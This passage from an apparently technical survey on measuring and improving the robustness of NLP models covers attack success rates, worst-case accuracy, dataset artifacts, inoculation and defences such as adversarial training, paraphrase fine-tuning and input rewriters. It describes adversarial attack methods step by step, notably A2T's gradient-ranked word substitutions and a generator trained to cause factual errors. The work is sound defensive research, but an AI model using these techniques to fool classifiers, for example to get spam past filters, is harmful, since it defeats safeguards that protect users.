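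Some papers divide by all the test items instead. Li and colleagues define the success rate as $F/N$ in their survey of out-of-distribution evaluation. This ratio cannot exceed clean accuracy, so it can make a weak model look robust. If a model has 60% clean accuracy and the attack makes every correct answer wrong, the success rate is 60% by this definition and 100% when the denominator is only the items the model originally got right.

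A paper's description of its success rate may not make clear which total the successful attacks were divided by. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) describes the rate as successful attacks divided by the number of samples. But it reports a 94.7% success rate against a model with 93.8% clean accuracy on IMDB. That would be impossible if the total were the whole test set, so the researchers probably counted only items that the model had answered correctly.

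### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 920 of 1,000 items correctly and an attack flips 690 of those correct answers. Readers then check the 690 altered texts and accept the recorded answer for 414 of them (60%), so those flips are valid. The tester counts the other 276 items as correct again.

| | All flips | Valid flips only |
|---|---|---|
| Items flipped | 690 | 414 |
| Attack success rate | 690/920 = 75% | 414/920 = 45% |
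| Accuracy under attack | 230/1,000 = 23% | 506/1,000 = 50.6% |

The corrected figure of 50.6% may still overstate the model's robustness. An attack usually stops at the first flip, so on 276 items the search ended with an invalid text. If it had continued, it might have found a valid one. Valid flips for half of those items would lower accuracy under attack to 36.8%, and valid flips for all of them would lower it to 23%. A longer search might also flip some of the 230 items that survived. The best remedy is to exclude each rejected text and resume the search on that item. This takes several rounds of human checking, so a tester may have to limit it to a random sample of the rejected items.

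Sampling adds further uncertainty. If readers check only 200 of the 690 texts, the 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which can shift the estimated accuracy under attack by almost 5 points in either direction.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter success rate. An attack counts only if it changes the model's answer, leaves the correct label unchanged and gets past a detector trained to recognise altered texts. By this measure, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%.

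Invalid texts probably explain less than half of this 89-point fall. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the labels, with an estimated error of 10–20%, and for three of the five attacks it found changed labels in 40% of cases on average. The detector, which was trained on TextFooler's own output, explains much of the rest. A tester who wants to measure the robustness of the model alone should correct for validity and report the detector's effect separately.

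### Average and worst case over several variants

Some tests use a fixed number $k$ of variants per item, such as five paraphrases of each question. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers variant $j$ of item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The average accuracy and the worst-case accuracy are

$$\bar A_k=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij},\qquad W_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}c_{ij}.$$

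An item counts towards $W_k$ only if the model gets every variant right. Papers use "consistency" for two measures. For contrast sets it means $W_k$, but for paraphrases it often means the share of items on which the model gives the same answer to every paraphrase, even if that answer is wrong.

Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different worst-case accuracies. Suppose each item has ten variants and both models average 90%. The first model gets all ten variants wrong on a tenth of the items, so its worst-case accuracy is 90%. The second gets exactly one variant wrong on every item, so its worst-case accuracy is 0%. A user who asks each question once, in a randomly chosen wording, has the same chance of a wrong answer from both. A spammer who can try all ten wordings of a message would get every message past the second model but only a tenth past the first. The average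 is therefore the better measure for ordinary use, and the worst case is better when someone can keep rewording an input until the model fails.

As with contrast sets, adding variants can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the share of items with identical answers. Lunardi and colleagues found that this share fell steadily as they added paraphrases, and took this as evidence that paraphrasing increasingly confuses models. But the share falls whenever a new paraphrase produces the first different answer to a question, even if that paraphrase is no harder than the others. Paraphrases that changed a question's meaning would lower it too.

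### Query budgets and random edits

In a search attack, the number of queries plays the role of $k$. Accuracy under attack cannot rise as the query limit per item, $q$, grows. A tester should therefore report it at several limits, such as 100 and 1,000 queries, and compare attacks at the same limit. An average query count over successful attacks alone can mislead, because an attack that stops early on difficult items will look efficient.

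The tester also needs to know how much harm the same kind of edit does when it is chosen at random. In one control, the tester makes random edits to each item, with the same number, types and constraints as the attack's edits, without querying the model to choose them. In a second control, the tester tries as many random versions of each item as the attack made queries, and counts the item as flipped if any version fools the model.

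Suppose a model's accuracy is 92% on unedited text, 86% after one set of random edits, 55% under repeated random edits and 23% under the attack. Editing alone then accounts for 6 points of the drop, repeated attempts for another 31, and the attack's way of choosing edits for the last 32. If accuracy had already fallen to 30% after one set of random edits, the model would have trouble with edited text in general, and the attack's search would add little. Readers should check the random edits too, because some will have changed the correct answer.

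Jin and colleagues ran a partial control of this kind. When they had TextFooler replace randomly chosen words, BERT's accuracy fell far less than under the full attack. TextFooler still selected the substitutes, so purely random edits would probably have lowered accuracy even less.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

None of these scores explains why a model fails. In natural language inference, one likely cause is that the hypothesis alone often reveals the label in the training data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MNLI's pairs from familiar genres. Always choosing the most common label would have given 34.3% and 35.4%.

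These cues come from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. For entailments, they often used general words such as "animal" or "instrument". For neutral pairs, they often added a purpose or a detail. For contradictions, they used negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment, and "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the data. Length is another cue, because neutral hypotheses tend to be longer than entailed ones.

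The presence of a cue in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each pair correctly. ESIM, which reads both sentences, scored 92.6% on the pairs the classifier got right and 71.3% on the pairs it got wrong, though the latter may also be harder for other reasons. The trigger attacks are more direct evidence, because adding a single word associated with contradiction to the hypothesis made ESIM fail on nearly every entailment pair.

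Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for each label. On one dataset, which a program had generated from existing annotations, their hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, compared with a previous best published result of 80.6%.

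A hypothesis-only model can also succeed legitimately, by using knowledge of the world. It could reject "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which is implausible whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be part of understanding language, and object mainly to statistical quirks of the dataset. They found that some single words were enough to predict the label in SNLI, and world knowledge can explain only part of this.

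Hypotheses written by language models have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis had high accuracy on data from three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns. Cues also remain in older datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the main signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI. Anyone who builds a new test set should therefore train a classifier on part of each input and check that it does no better than guessing.

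### Inoculation

A model may fail on a challenge set because its training data had too few similar examples, or because it cannot learn the ability. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish these causes. They continue a model's training on a few examples from the challenge set, then test it on other challenge examples and on the original test set. If $A$ is the original test accuracy before this extra training, and $B$ and $B'$ are the challenge accuracies before and after it, the share of the gap that closes is

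$$\frac{B'-B}{A-B}.$$

If the gap closes and the original accuracy holds, Liu and colleagues conclude that the training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model. If the original accuracy falls, this suggests that the two datasets conflict, for example because they have different cues. Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues and to Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

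| Challenge set | Change on the challenge set | Change on the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Accuracy stayed high |
| Spelling, length | Little improvement | None |
| Numbers | ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples | Substantial fall |
| Distracting sentences | BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap with 400 examples | Fall of 7% |

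The result for numbers shows that a closed gap can be misleading. A model is unlikely to learn to reason about quantities from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score over 80% on this set. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral. BiDAF probably learned a similar shortcut, ignoring the last sentence of a passage, where the distracting sentence always appeared.

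A model could also close the gap on the negation test by learning to ignore the phrase "and false is not true", without improving at negation. A tester can check for this by inoculating a model with one construction and testing it on another that requires the same ability. The challenge examples also need balanced labels. All the pairs in the antonym stress test are contradictions, so inoculation would only teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time.

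A gap that remains after training is also ambiguous, since the model might learn from more examples. The cause is clearer in paraphrase identification, where training on PAWS pairs greatly improved BERT's score on that set but a model that ignores word order still did badly. That model could not have learned the task from any number of examples, because it has no access to the word order that distinguishes the pairs.

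Later experiments also found side effects. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) inoculated RoBERTa models with 100 to 300 altered examples of a table-inference task. The models improved on altered examples but did worse on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns inference, with much less on question answering.

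### Different results from the same training

Chance can determine whether a model learns a shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores varied widely on HANS, the challenge set that tests for faulty rules about shared words. The table shows scores on non-entailment pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

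| HANS pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The original HANS experiment tested one BERT model, which failed on every pair with the subject and object swapped. The 100 runs show that this was an unusually bad result, although the average run also did poorly. The failure on passives varies much less between runs, so it is better evidence about BERT and its training data in general.

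The variation between runs matters most when researchers compare training methods. On the lexical overlap pairs, scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 17 points. Even with ten runs of each method, the difference between their averages has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions can fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this explanation. Models that did well on the overlap pairs and models that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low error.

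Repeating a prompt does not measure variation between training runs, because every answer comes from the same trained model. A tester with access to only one model can report how robust that model is, but not whether another run of the same training would produce the same weakness.

### Other explanations for a failure

A model may do worse on a paraphrase because it had memorised the original question. Lunardi and colleagues conjecture this because older benchmarks tended to have more models that scored higher on the original wording. The correlation between a benchmark's release date and the number of such models was only $-0.33$. With six benchmarks, it would have to be stronger than about $-0.8$ to be statistically significant. A tester can check this explanation by writing new questions after the model's release and paraphrasing them. The new questions should show little or no drop if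 memorisation caused it, but the drop should remain if the model is sensitive to wording.

Some errors come from questionable labels. All 100 of the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained gave the wrong answer on the same 526 of 9,815 MNLI examples. In one, the premise is that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The recorded label is "entailment", although the premise mentions no report. Exactly half of the models were right on another example, in which the premise is that more government saving may push interest rates down, and the hypothesis is "Interest rates should increase to increase saving". The recorded label is "contradiction", but "neutral" seems at least as good.

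When annotators disagree about an example's label, an edit may move a model from one defensible answer to another. Comparing the attack's success rates on examples with unanimous and disputed labels shows how much this matters. A much lower rate on the unanimous examples would suggest that the attack mostly exploits doubtful labels.

An edit may also fool a model by making the text unusual, even if the meaning is clear. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that attacks can produce text that rarely occurs in practice, especially attacks that follow gradients without checking whether the result is natural. To test for this, the tester can compare the attack's edits with random edits that a language model rates as equally improbable. If both do similar harm, the unusual text is probably the cause. Such failures matter less in ordinary use than in systems that face determined attackers or where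 a single error could be disastrous.

These explanations can each apply to different items in the same test, so a tester should read a sample of the failures and sort them by likely cause before drawing conclusions about the model's understanding.

### Whether kinds of robustness go together

Gupta and colleagues compared several kinds of test on models with up to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 19 models and took 101 combinations of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022. On 14 combinations with out-of-distribution data, at least one model scored over 90% on the original test and lost no more than 3 points on the new data, so these combinations no longer show a weakness in the best fine-tuned models.

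Results on challenge sets were mixed. For each set, the next table shows the best score among models that scored at least 85% on their original test, and how far that score is below the same model's original score.

| Challenge set | Best score | Points below the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word replacements by Glockner and colleagues | 97.9% | none (6.7 higher) |
| Edited film reviews from the IMDB contrast set | 95.7% | 0.3 |
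| Distracting sentences (AddSent) | 84.1 F1 | 9.7 |
| HANS, constituent rule | 71.2% | 21.1 |
| PAWS, pairs from Quora | 50.9% | 42.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | 49.6% | 42.5 |

Models trained to recognise duplicate questions all scored above 89% on the usual test, but some did far worse on CheckList's tests, where the lowest score was 51%. Larger models were generally better, though not on every test. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets. It got every example in a set right much less often than would be expected from its accuracy on the original examples. Prompting it to write out its reasoning did not raise this rate on any dataset.

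A model can therefore pass one kind of test and fail another. But Gupta and colleagues did not calculate correlations between scores on the different kinds, so their results do not show whether models that do better on one tend to do better on the others.

Altinisik and colleagues measured two kinds of robustness on the same eight models, which allows a more direct comparison. One model was a standard BERT, and the other seven had extra training meant to make them more robust. All eight were trained on IMDB film reviews, with Yelp reviews as the out-of-distribution data. In their figures, the correlation between average attack success rate and accuracy on Yelp is about 0.5. Models that were easier to attack thus tended to do slightly better on unfamiliar data, but with only eight models this could be due to chance.

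Robustness to one attack did not guarantee robustness to another. TextFooler succeeded on 94.7% of examples against a model trained on perturbed word embeddings and on 80.6% against standard BERT. A2T, which also replaces words with synonyms, reversed the order, succeeding on 43.0% against the specially trained model and 59.5% against standard BERT.

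## Training on altered text

A developer whose model fails on perturbed text can train it on such text. The simplest way is data augmentation, in which the developer runs an attack once on the training examples, pairs each altered text with its correct answer and adds the pairs to the training data. These examples target the weaknesses the model had before the extra training, so the retrained model may have others that they do not cover.

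Adversarial training generates new examples against the current model as training proceeds. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\ell$ its loss, $y_i$ the correct answer to training text $x_i$, and $S(x_i)$ the set of allowed alterations, which should leave that answer unchanged. The aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(\theta;x',y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the most harmful alteration of each text, which an attack can only approximate. The weights change throughout training, so the attack has to keep searching for new alterations. For images, a single gradient step yields a new example, but Jia and Liang considered adversarial training infeasible where only slow attacks exist. TextFooler needs about 60 queries for an SNLI hypothesis, so attacking all of the roughly 550,000 training pairs once would take about 33 million queries.

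### Learning the attack instead of the task

Jia and Liang tried augmentation on the reading comprehension model BiDAF. Having crowdworkers correct a distracting sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected sentences their program generated. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered passages, and another on the original passages alone.

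They then tested both models on ordinary passages, on AddSent and on a variant of AddSent. The variant puts the distracting sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Trained on original passages | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
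| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Changed AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The extra training closed 87% of the gap in scores between AddSent and the original passages, but only 12% for the changed version. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The model probably used the two cues together, because ignoring every last sentence would have made it miss all the answers there, and its score on the original passages fell by only 0.7 points.

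The model had learned to recognise the attack and was hardly better at telling whether a sentence answers the question. A developer can remove these two cues by placing the distractors at random positions and drawing fake answers from a large pool. But a program that writes thousands of distractors from about 50 grammar rules will leave other patterns in them, so the developer should keep at least one version of the attack out of the training data and test on it.

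### A2T's cheaper search

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces the A2T attack, which is designed to generate new adversarial examples for training with little computation.

1. The model first trains on unaltered text.
2. Before each further pass through the data, the program attacks training examples in random order until it has adversarial examples for a set fraction of the training data.
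3. For each text, it computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of every word and ranks the words by the size of that gradient, $I_i=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L\rVert_1$.
4. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries near neighbours from synonym-aware embeddings. It rejects those with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much according to a small version of BERT. It keeps the most harmful substitute, moves on to the next word and stops when the label flips.
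5. The model trains on the original and altered texts together, using the original labels, and the program returns to step 2.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from step 3. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes 215 queries for an average IMDB review before it has replaced anything. A2T ranks all the words with one forward and one backward pass. It also tries fewer substitutes per word and uses a sentence encoder that needs less computation. The ranking is less exact because the gradient predicts the effect of a small change in a word's embedding, not the effect of replacing the word. This matters less in training than in testing, because training examples have to be hard but not the hardest possible.

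Yoo and Qi used A2T to train BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, Yelp reviews and SNLI. They reported that this made the models more robust to A2T and other word-substitution attacks, and that it could also improve ordinary accuracy and accuracy on data from other sources.

Other results are much less encouraging. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, tested BERT classifiers on four datasets against five attacks, with and without adversarial training. Across the 20 combinations of dataset and attack, the training changed the share of failed attacks by between $-8.5$ and $+2.7$ points. On SST-2, which contains short film review excerpts, it also lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 88.4%. They did not use A2T but followed the procedure of Alzantot and colleagues, who had found no benefit from it in 2018. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but "adversarial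 training" covers procedures with very different effects.

### Training on edits that change the answer

A2T only adds examples that should keep their label. Counterfactually augmented data also includes examples with small edits that change the label, so the model trains on nearly identical texts with different answers. Kaushik and colleagues collected such data for sentiment and inference. They found that classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did almost as well on each kind as classifiers trained on that kind alone, and they relied less on misleading cues such as a film's genre.

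Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reached the opposite conclusion for inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Models trained on the augmented data generalised no better to other datasets than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples.

Kaushik and colleagues' revised test examples came from the same editing process as their training data, so a model could improve by learning how annotators tend to edit. Huang and colleagues tested on data from other sources, where learning those habits is of little help.

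About 1,670 original inference pairs with four revisions each make some 8,300 pairs, but they describe only about 1,670 scenes. An ordinary sample of the same size covers several times as many. The edits therefore give the model more detail about a few distinctions but less variety than the ordinary sample. If annotators often replace one activity with another and seldom change a quantity, the model gets many training examples about activities and few about numbers.

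Counterfactual data may therefore make models rely less on the particular cues that annotators edit, without improving inference in general. The method may also suit sentiment better than entailment, since a few opinion words often determine a sentiment label, whereas entailment can depend on any word in either sentence.

### Fine-tuning for agreement across paraphrases

Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used it to make three small models answer more consistently when a multiple-choice question is reworded.

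The questions came from four existing benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of each question. Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B on the original and both paraphrases, with the answer options in eight different orders. A question entered the dataset only if Llama answered exactly one or two of the three wordings correctly in all eight orders. This left 7,192 training questions, about 70% of them on mathematics.

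The training has no separate penalty for disagreement. The model learns to write out a paraphrase of the question, check that the same option is still correct, and give the answer with a short justification. Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation $s_i$ of the model's accuracy across the three wordings of question $i$ and calculating

$$-\log_2\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\Big).$$

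The table converts these scores back into the average standard deviation in percentage points, where lower means more consistent.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, before → after | Spread across wordings, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
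| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama's consistency improved most, but the dataset consists of questions on which Llama had been inconsistent. Any retraining that moved its errors to other questions would make it look more consistent on this dataset. The questions were selected without using Mistral or Qwen, and their gains are much smaller.

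The fine-tuned models also received a prompt that asked for the paraphrase before the answer, while the untrained models received an ordinary one, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt. Giving the untrained models the new prompt would separate the two effects, and so would training a model on the original wordings alone.

### Training on paraphrases chosen to cause errors

*Hallucination-R1* replaces general-purpose paraphrases with ones from a generator trained to cause factual errors. The generator starts from Qwen2.5-3B and is trained with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards paraphrases that keep the original meaning and differ from others in the same batch. The second also rewards paraphrases that make a question-answering model answer incorrectly. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning, and those that don't receive no reward.

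The training experiment used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on these paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The model learned to answer each paraphrase with the original answer. For the test, four models wrote eight paraphrases of each question. The table gives the results on paraphrases from the generator and from DeepSeek-V3.

| Test questions | Paraphrases by | Average accuracy | Right on every paraphrase | Right on at least one |
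|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | The generator | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA | The generator | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

The model became more consistent, even on styles of paraphrase it had not trained on. But there were fewer questions that it answered correctly in at least one of the eight attempts. This suggests the training mainly made existing knowledge more stable. Average accuracy rose, which helps a user who asks once, but a user who tries several wordings and can recognise the right answer is slightly worse off.

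The experiment, which the paper describes as preliminary, compares the trained model only with the untrained one. It therefore does not show whether training on error-causing paraphrases works better than training on ordinary paraphrases, or even on the same number of original questions. Training on SimpleQuestions in any wording may teach a model what answers in that dataset usually look like, which could explain why the gains were larger on SimpleQuestions than on PopQA.

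### Correcting the average shift

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, correct a model's outputs without retraining it. They start from the observation that random changes to a prompt can push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. If $M(x)$ is one such value and $\delta$ a random perturbation, the average shift is

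$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big].$$

The simplest correction subtracts a constant from $M$. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, and gives $+1$ to a text where "yes" is correct and $-1$ to one where "no" is correct. If typing errors lower every score by 1.5, the first text drops to $-0.5$ and the model gets it wrong. Adding 1.5 to all scores corrects the error, but it also raises the clean "no" text from $-1$ to $+0.5$, so the model now gets that text wrong. If the typing errors instead pushed "yes" texts down and "no" texts up by equal amounts, the average shift would be zero and the constant could not help.

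Zhou and colleagues therefore also fit a correction that depends on the input, using linear regression on the model's internal representation. The fit needs clean prompts and perturbed copies but no correct answers. They tested the correction on nine classification tasks with the base versions of three open models, using 200 examples per task and 200 perturbations of each example. They included only tasks where perturbation lowered a model's accuracy by more than 1%. The perturbations were either format changes, which altered the prompt's layout, or text changes, which added typing errors, markup and invisible characters. The figures are averages over tasks, and all accuracy changes are relative.

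| Change | Model | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen-3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The correction is worthwhile only if enough prompts contain such changes. For Llama and text changes, it regains roughly two thirds of a 21.3% loss, or about 14%, on perturbed prompts, but lowers performance by 16.4% on clean ones. By this rough calculation, it improves performance overall only if more than half of all prompts are perturbed. Zhou and colleagues propose an extra term in the regression that lets the developer adjust the balance between clean and perturbed prompts.

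The method targets random changes, so these results provide little evidence about how it would perform against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change. It also requires access to the model's weights. Early results suggest that it can work for generated answers if applied at the right layer. When text changes lowered Qwen's score on school arithmetic by 34.3 points, correcting the representation at layer 8 recovered 69% of the drop, but correcting it at layer 32 lowered the score further. Some text changes can be handled without this method. For example, a short program can strip invisible characters from a prompt before the model receives it.

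### Finding the part of an answer that changed

A summary can stay mostly the same after a perturbation and still get one number or name wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, argue that training for similarity between whole outputs can miss such errors. Their method, S²R², splits the text at punctuation marks, represents each segment by a vector, and matches the segments produced from the clean and perturbed inputs. If $d_u$ is the distance between segment $u$ and its matches, the method adds to the usual training loss

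$$\bar d+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(e^{\beta d_1}+\dots+e^{\beta d_U}\big).$$

The first term, $\bar d$, is the average distance over all $U$ segments. For a large $\beta$, the second term is close to the largest distance, so one badly changed segment counts heavily. Another penalty keeps the LoRA matrices small, on the theory that large updates can amplify the effect of a perturbation.

Li and colleagues trained three models to summarise news and biomedical articles, and compared S²R² with SMART and R3F, two earlier ways of training for consistent outputs. The results were mixed. For Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, perturbations lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by 7.5% with S²R² and 12.4% with SMART. But perturbations changed the meaning of the summaries more with S²R² (0.553) than with SMART (0.488), on a scale where 0 means no change.

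For BART, an older and smaller model, the reported average ROUGE-L loss on news articles is 0.12%, which is 81% less than SMART's. But the three losses behind this average are 0.06%, 0.15% and 0.57%, and their mean is 0.26%, which makes the reduction about 60%. Either way, both methods lose less than 1%.

The evaluation also has a gap in how it measures meaning, where the method should be strongest. Its measure is based on BERTScore, which compares whole summaries and may barely change when a single name or number is wrong. Counting altered facts in the summaries would test the claim directly. Li and colleagues did not test the segment loss and the penalty on large updates separately, so either could be responsible for the gains.

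### Rewriting suspicious inputs

A developer who cannot retrain a classifier can use another model to repair altered text before the classifier reads it. Gupta and colleagues trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to undo TextFooler's changes. They ran TextFooler on the training set and saved every intermediate version of each text. T5 learned to restore the original from each version and to return unaltered texts unchanged.

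The next table compares the rewriter with adversarial training. For each attack, it shows the percentage of attempts that failed, which is 100% minus the attack success rate, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler failed | DeepWordBug failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 92.4% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| SST-2 | Adversarial training | 88.4% | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| SST-2 | Rewriter | 92.0% | 24.0% | 25.3% |
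| AG's News | None | 94.9% | 18.2% | 38.9% |
| AG's News | Adversarial training | 94.1% | 19.1% | 39.7% |
| AG's News | Rewriter | 94.7% | 73.0% | 49.7% |
| MNLI | None | 83.5% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| MNLI | Adversarial training | 80.8% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| MNLI | Rewriter | 83.0% | 16.1% | 9.5% |

The rewriter helped even against DeepWordBug, which changes characters instead of words, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered text only slightly. But most attacks on SST-2 and MNLI still succeeded. The SST-2 rewriter also raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks on a RoBERTa classifier from 5.0% to 25.1% on the same data. It hardly transferred to entailment, where the share rose from 1.1% to 2.8%.

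Larger rewriters worked better. Across five attacks on SST-2, an average of 20.4% of attempts failed with no defence, 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Even the standard rewriter, with 220 million parameters, raised the time per input to 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

A rewriter can also learn to reverse the meaning of genuine text. When TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", it turned praise into criticism. A rewriter trained on this pair learns to turn the criticism back into praise, which the evaluation would count as a successful defence. It may then do the same to a real reviewer's complaint.

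### Choosing a method and recognising failure

For a classifier that the developer can retrain, fresh examples from an attack that needs little compute, such as A2T, are a better first choice than a fixed set. Training on perturbed word embeddings avoids the search for words. If the developer can only use the classifier through an interface and cannot change it, a rewriter is suitable. Fine-tuning on paraphrases best suits an instructed model whose users phrase their questions in many ways. Correcting the average shift suits known variations in layout. The large language models that these studies fine-tuned or corrected have at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the leading models of 2026 would gain.

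Developers should first check for wrong labels. Training programs usually give altered text the same label as the original, but in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people who read BAE's altered reviews agreed with that label only slightly more often than chance. Training on those reviews would be close to training on random labels. A language model can filter the examples, as in *Hallucination-R1*, but people should label a sample of what it accepts. If many of the copied labels in that sample are wrong, the developer should change the attack's constraints before training on any of its output.

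Clean accuracy may fall because of such labels or because altered text was given too much weight. Mixing in more original text often helps. The developer should also weigh the lost accuracy against the expected share of perturbed inputs, because 4 points on ordinary inputs is a lot to lose for protection against a rare attack.

A model may also improve only against the attack used in training, as BiDAF did, and testing it with other attacks is the only way to find this out. A useful control is a model trained for just as long on the same amount of extra text, left unaltered. If the control improves as much, the perturbations did not add to the gain.

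Training a model to keep its answer can also make it overstable. A model that has learned to ignore changes of wording may also ignore the change from "guitar" to "violin". The consistency scores in these studies would not reveal this, because every paraphrase is supposed to have the same answer. Developers should therefore also test edits that change the correct answer, and add some to the training data if the model misses them.

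## Training on perturbed word embeddings

Most of the time in adversarial training on text goes to searching for words that cause the model to make errors. A developer can avoid this search by using the gradient to perturb the word embeddings directly. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to actual words, so whether this training also protects the model against adversarial text is an open question.

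### The objective and the gradient loop

Let $X_i$ be the embeddings of training text $i$, joined into one long vector, and $\delta$ a perturbation of the same size. The developer chooses a radius $\varepsilon$ and trains the weights $\theta$ to solve

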